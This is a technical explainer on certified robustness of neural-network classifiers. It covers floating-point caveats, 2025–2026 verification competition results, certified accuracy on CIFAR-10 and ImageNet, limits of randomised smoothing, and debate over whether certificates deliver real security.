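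The construction for real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic. One of its building blocks finds the smaller of two numbers by adding and subtracting them. If one number is 1 and the other is extremely small, rounding erases the small one and the result is 0. The new proof has to control every such error, but it also uses rounding. A network without an activation function can represent only straight-line functions in real arithmetic, but with rounding it can represent every function the theorem covers. For example, adding 100,000,000 to x and then subtracting it produces a step function.

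This guarantee applies only if the deployed network uses the precision, rounding rule and left-to-right order of addition specified in the theorem. The interval calculation uses the same rules. A library that adds in another order may compute a different function, which the guarantee would not cover.

The theorem also doesn't provide a training method. Its construction must start from an ideal robust classifier whose answer is known for every possible input, but developers have labels for only a limited number of examples and must use training to infer the rest. According to the paper, the best provably robust networks for CIFAR-10 reach less than 63% accuracy, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. The theorem establishes that floating-point arithmetic doesn't make this gap unavoidable.

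## How much certificates cover in practice

Even a certificate that allows for rounding covers only one network, one input and one region. The practical value of certificates depends on how often verifiers can issue them for realistic networks, how large the certified regions are, and whether those regions include the input changes that occur in use.

### Results from the verification competition

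The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools on a shared set of problems, using cloud hardware of equal cost. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as 100 images to certify at one radius for one network, with a time limit for each problem. A tool gains 10 points for a correct certificate or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

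In 2025 there were 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and nine extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The smallest network had 275 parameters (adjustable weights and constants) and the largest had 138 million.

By July 2026 the contest had grown to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top six tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth. The highest possible score was 2,400.

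| Tool | Score | Certificates | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

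α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, but this doesn't mean that it could certify 94% of the regions. A problem also counts as solved if the tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 180 problems with fully connected image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 152, and 127 of its answers were counterexamples. Nearly a third of all the problems also come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every one of them.

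A tool can also earn points for stability without proving it. SobolBox searches for a network's most extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs found violate it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still earned full points on two benchmarks because its answers happened to be correct.

SuperSimple runs a standard attack, then computes linear bounds, and never splits a problem into cases as branch and bound does. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many certificates. So a simple attack is enough for most of the unstable regions in the contest, and branch and bound helps mainly with the stable ones. The comparison slightly understates how much simple bounds can certify, because some benchmark designers removed images that such bounds could already certify.

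### Large networks, small regions

In the image benchmarks, a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2026.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
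| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binarized networks for traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network is the only one for which α,β-CROWN solved every problem. The regions in that benchmark allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A region in which only one pixel varies has at most three dimensions (one per colour channel), however many parameters the network has.

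The vision transformers are the smallest networks in the table, with only two or three layers. Their designers replaced one type of layer with a simpler one to make verification feasible. Both classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At an l-infinity radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems undecided after 100 seconds each.

Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 of these regions were stable. That could be an advance, but we can't tell from this benchmark. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "stable" would have got the same score. There is also some reason to doubt ACT's result, because on a benchmark where other tools found counterexamples in eight of 72 regions, ACT found one of them and incurred penalties on seven problems.

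The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that linear bounds alone could certify, and include a small proportion with known adversarial examples to catch unsound tools. The shares for these benchmarks therefore don't estimate how many ordinary photographs a verifier can certify.

### Two aerospace problems

Verifiers do better on small networks with few varying inputs, and some industrial applications use such networks. One benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, contains three networks that use sensor data from several moments in a flight to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs.

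The company proposed three kinds of property. The first is local robustness of the estimate when between two and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. The second requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. The third requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, producing 45 certificates and 17 counterexamples. The counterexamples may be more useful to an engineer, because they identify specific readings at which the network violates a property. The robustness properties cover only the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen test points, so even 62 certificates would not have covered a whole flight.

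The other problem is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the DeepSafe study. Its standard benchmark has 186 problems on 45 networks with 300 neurons each. When researchers first posed these problems, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT solved each of the first 45 in less than three seconds. The networks have only five inputs, which makes splitting the input region practical, so this progress doesn't carry over directly to images.

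### Certified accuracy on standard images

Competition problems are a selection, so measuring how much of a dataset certificates cover requires running the verifier on a whole test set. Ladner and colleagues report such results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes adversarial and interval training. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 images on each network.

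A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so the network classifies every undecided image correctly. The share of correctly classified images with a counterexample then follows by subtraction.

| Images and l-infinity radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct, but with a counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
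| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

These figures also bound accuracy under the strongest possible attack, which is at least the certified accuracy and at most the sum of the certified and undecided shares. It lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust, because more than twice as many images are undecided for it.

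At 8/255, by contrast, a better verifier can't help much. Even if every undecided image turned out to be stable, the standard network's certified accuracy would rise only to 36.83%, and only a better network could raise it further. The loss in ordinary accuracy is also larger than at 2/255.

Certified training has many settings, and most of them trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Earlier papers usually compared methods at a single setting each. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, looked for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. An automatic search tried 300 settings per method on each problem. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised both accuracies of SABR by more than one percentage point above earlier results, and the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an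 older method that combines intervals with linear bounds, by almost six points. At 8/255, the old and new methods did about equally well, and the paper finds only marginal progress since interval training began.

Some of the reported progress in this field may also be due to how it is measured. Researchers commonly choose settings by comparing results on the test images, which inflates the final score on those images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the settings on separate images, every front they obtained was worse. The networks in the table come from the same line of work and may share this bias.

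The search also takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which settings were on the front. The longer limit adds some certificates, but researchers apparently don't need it to compare training methods.

### Certificates for ImageNet

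On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, most certificates use the l2 norm and avoid searching through cases. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The networks use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without stretching it, so the product of the layers' norms is exactly 1 instead of growing with depth as it does in ordinary networks. When the input moves by d, the list of scores changes by at most d, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·d. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2.

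LipNeXt improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. This is evidence against the common objection that deterministic certificates work only for small networks.

Randomised smoothing can use an existing network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts with an ImageNet classifier that has 88.6% ordinary accuracy. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise, denoises each noisy copy of an image before it reaches the classifier. The method can also denoise each copy five times and take a vote over the results. Compared with using a single result, voting raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

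A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If each result is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a majority of five is right with probability 0.991, and the certified radius grows from 1.28σ to 2.38σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If each result is right with probability 0.4 and there are only two classes, the majority is right with probability 0.317. Voting therefore helps on easy images, which are the ones that receive certificates, and hurts on difficult ones.

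Smoothing has a further limit that does not depend on the network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists results for handwritten digits with σ = 0.25. Ordinary smoothing certified 93.8% of the images at radius 0.25 and 69.0% at 0.75. A training method called Consistency raised the figure at 0.75 to 96.0%, but neither method certified any images at radius 1.

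The sudden drop comes from sampling. If all N noisy copies get the same class, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the class has a probability of at least

0.001^(1/N).

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the lower confidence bound on the top class's probability is at most 0.99993, even if the network classifies every copy correctly. This limits the certified radius to 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. More noise raises the limit but also makes the images harder to classify.

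### Inputs outside the test set

Certified accuracy estimates how often a new input will be both correctly classified and certifiable. The first network in the table above has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65.1% to 67.0%. This assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images and that nobody used the test images to choose the settings. Certified accuracy might be very different on photographs from another camera.

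A new photograph usually needs its own certificate, which is for the predicted class because nobody has labelled the photograph with its correct class. If the developers retrain the network, even on the same data with a different random seed, they need to compute every certificate again.

The time a certificate takes per input determines whether it can be used while a system is running. A self-driving car can't wait 1,000 seconds for branch and bound. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Smoothing needs many runs, but they are independent, so a developer can spread them over as many processors as the budget allows.

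### Which changes a ball contains

A certificate in one norm may provide little protection in another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the conversion. Suppose a network with d inputs has a certificate of radius r in the l_p norm, and an attacker uses a norm l_q with q larger than p. The certificate then covers the attacker's changes only up to

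r · d^(1/q − 1/p).

An l2 certificate of radius r, for an input with d values, covers all l-infinity changes of up to r/√d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a certificate of l2 radius 1 covers l-infinity changes of up to 1/388. This is about 0.66/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image.

Converting an l-infinity certificate to an l2 certificate keeps the radius the same, but that radius may be very small for l2. A certificate of l-infinity radius 2/255 also covers every l2 change of up to 2/255. An attacker allowed an l2 change of 0.5 could change one pixel value by half its range.

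Many natural changes affect all pixels in a coordinated way. Brightening a photograph by 10/255 moves it outside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by their full range. An l-infinity ball containing the shifted picture would need radius 1 and would therefore contain every possible picture, so no useful certificate could cover that ball.

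One remedy is to describe the change by a few numbers and verify the network over their ranges. For brightness, the region is the line segment of images x + t·(1, …, 1) with t between two limits. Adding one layer in front of the network makes t the only input. A verifier can handle such a region even if the change is far too large for it to handle a ball of the same size in all the pixels.

A competition benchmark does something similar for slanted handwriting. A generator network produces slanted versions of a digit and passes them to a classifier. Each region is a ball in the space of the generator's few control variables. α,β-CROWN and five other tools solved all 72 problems, certifying 64 regions and refuting eight. Each certificate covers every image the generator can produce from that region, but it doesn't establish that real handwriting slants in the same way.

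MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, covers camera movements. It finds the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves slightly forwards or turns, and uses the box formed by these ranges as the verifier's region. An ordinary verifier can process this box, but the box ignores how pixels change together, so it also contains images that no camera position would produce. α,β-CROWN certified 93 of the 100 regions and refuted six. The movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera moves much further than that between two frames.

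Enclosing real changes in a box also means that a counterexample may not correspond to any real change. The competition's sentence classifiers take embeddings, lists of 30 numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and used the smallest box that contained all their embeddings. α,β-CROWN certified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

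A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. It disproves the property as stated, but a language expert might have nothing to correct. The ACAS Xu counterexamples from DeepSafe raised the same issue. Points that match no sentence don't weaken a certificate, though they can make it harder to obtain. But a new wording may have an embedding outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

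### Certified regions that are too large

A certified radius can be too large. If the certified ball extends past the point where the correct class changes, the network is provably wrong on part of the ball. This fault is called excessive invariance, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

Geometry limits how large a radius can sensibly be. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the average of any two images is within l-infinity distance 0.5 of both. No classifier can be stable at radius 0.5 around two images that belong to different classes, because it would have to give their average both classes.

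Problems can begin at smaller radii. Researchers often use an l-infinity radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits, as Kaulen and colleagues did in part of their study of training methods. A change of this size can dim the strokes of a white "3" on a black background to 70% brightness and add the missing strokes of an "8" at 30%. People might still read the result as a 3, but they might not all agree.

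The l2 norm allows more concentrated changes. One of the GloRo Nets described earlier had certificates of l2 radius 1.58 on digits. Raising nine black pixels to mid-grey is a change of √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, which is within that radius. This might be enough to close the gap at the top of a "4" and make it look like a "9". If people agreed that it had become a 9, every certificate for a "4" that covers such an image would also prove that the classifier mislabels it.

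The risk of certifying an answer past the point where the true class changes is much less of a concern for colour photographs at 2/255 or 8/255, since such changes rarely alter what a person sees. The risk grows as researchers compete for larger radii. Average certified radius, a common measure for smoothed classifiers, counts the radius of every correctly classified test image, regardless of where the true class changes. A network can therefore improve its score by keeping the same answer beyond the true boundary.

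Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little by itself, since all or none of the other images in a dataset might lie within that distance. Regions adapted to the spacing of the labelled data partly address this, but where no labelled example is nearby, someone still has to look at the images near the edge of the region and decide what they show.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

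Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Researchers know the correct labels in a test set, so they can count certificates only for correct answers. A deployed system has no labels, so a certificate could belong to a clean image that the network classifies correctly, a clean image that it misclassifies, or an adversarial example.

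They conclude that a certificate can't reveal whether someone has tampered with an input, and that only the absence of a certificate is reliable enough to act on. The first conclusion is correct, but the second goes too far when the attacker can make only limited changes. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certificate of radius ε or more. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same class, and any tampering didn't change the answer.

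If the network classified the original input correctly, an adversarial example's certified radius must be smaller than the distance the attacker moved the input. In the example network, an attacker who starts at (1, 0) might move to (1, −0.9), where the class is B. The l-infinity robust radius there is 0.15, although the attacker moved the input by 0.9. If the defender expects changes of up to 0.5 and has the system answer only when the certified radius is at least that large, the system refuses this input. GloRo Nets also answer only when the certificate reaches the chosen radius.

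This reply assumes that attackers stay within the limit, and real attackers may not. Someone who can replace the whole image, rotate it or put a sticker on the object isn't confined to a small ball. Cullen and colleagues also list threats that such certificates don't address, including hidden behaviour planted during training and the theft of a model. A company that drops its other defences because its classifier is "certified" could become less secure than before.

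They also claim that certificates can help attackers. A certificate identifies a ball that contains no counterexample, so an attacker can skip that ball and search further away. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. But a certificate doesn't create a new weakness, and anyone with a copy of the network can compute one. Secrecy matters mainly when the attacker can send inputs to a system but can't inspect it.

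*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates. It treats resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, because a system that fails when pixels change imperceptibly is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. Certificates also end the cycle in which new attacks break each proposed defence, because no future attack can succeed inside a correctly certified ball. The paper also suggests that the loss of accuracy may not be fundamental, which agrees with the existence theorems for certifiable networks but not yet with results at 8/255.

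The two positions are compatible on most technical points, since one concerns what a certificate proves within its assumptions and the other concerns what people will believe it proves. Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the language of guarantees encourages complacency. They present no measurements of how users of certified systems behave, so this argument is a plausible warning rather than a finding. They do cite studies of how explanations of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data, affect people's confidence in it.

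Cullen and colleagues' practical proposals don't depend on the answer to that question. Developers choosing a method would need to know how much memory it uses, how long it takes and how well it runs in parallel on data like their own. VNN-COMP provides this kind of comparison for verifiers that bound a network's outputs, but not for smoothing or Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues also call for shared, openly audited code, modeled on OpenDP, a project that reviews both the programs and the proofs behind privacy guarantees.
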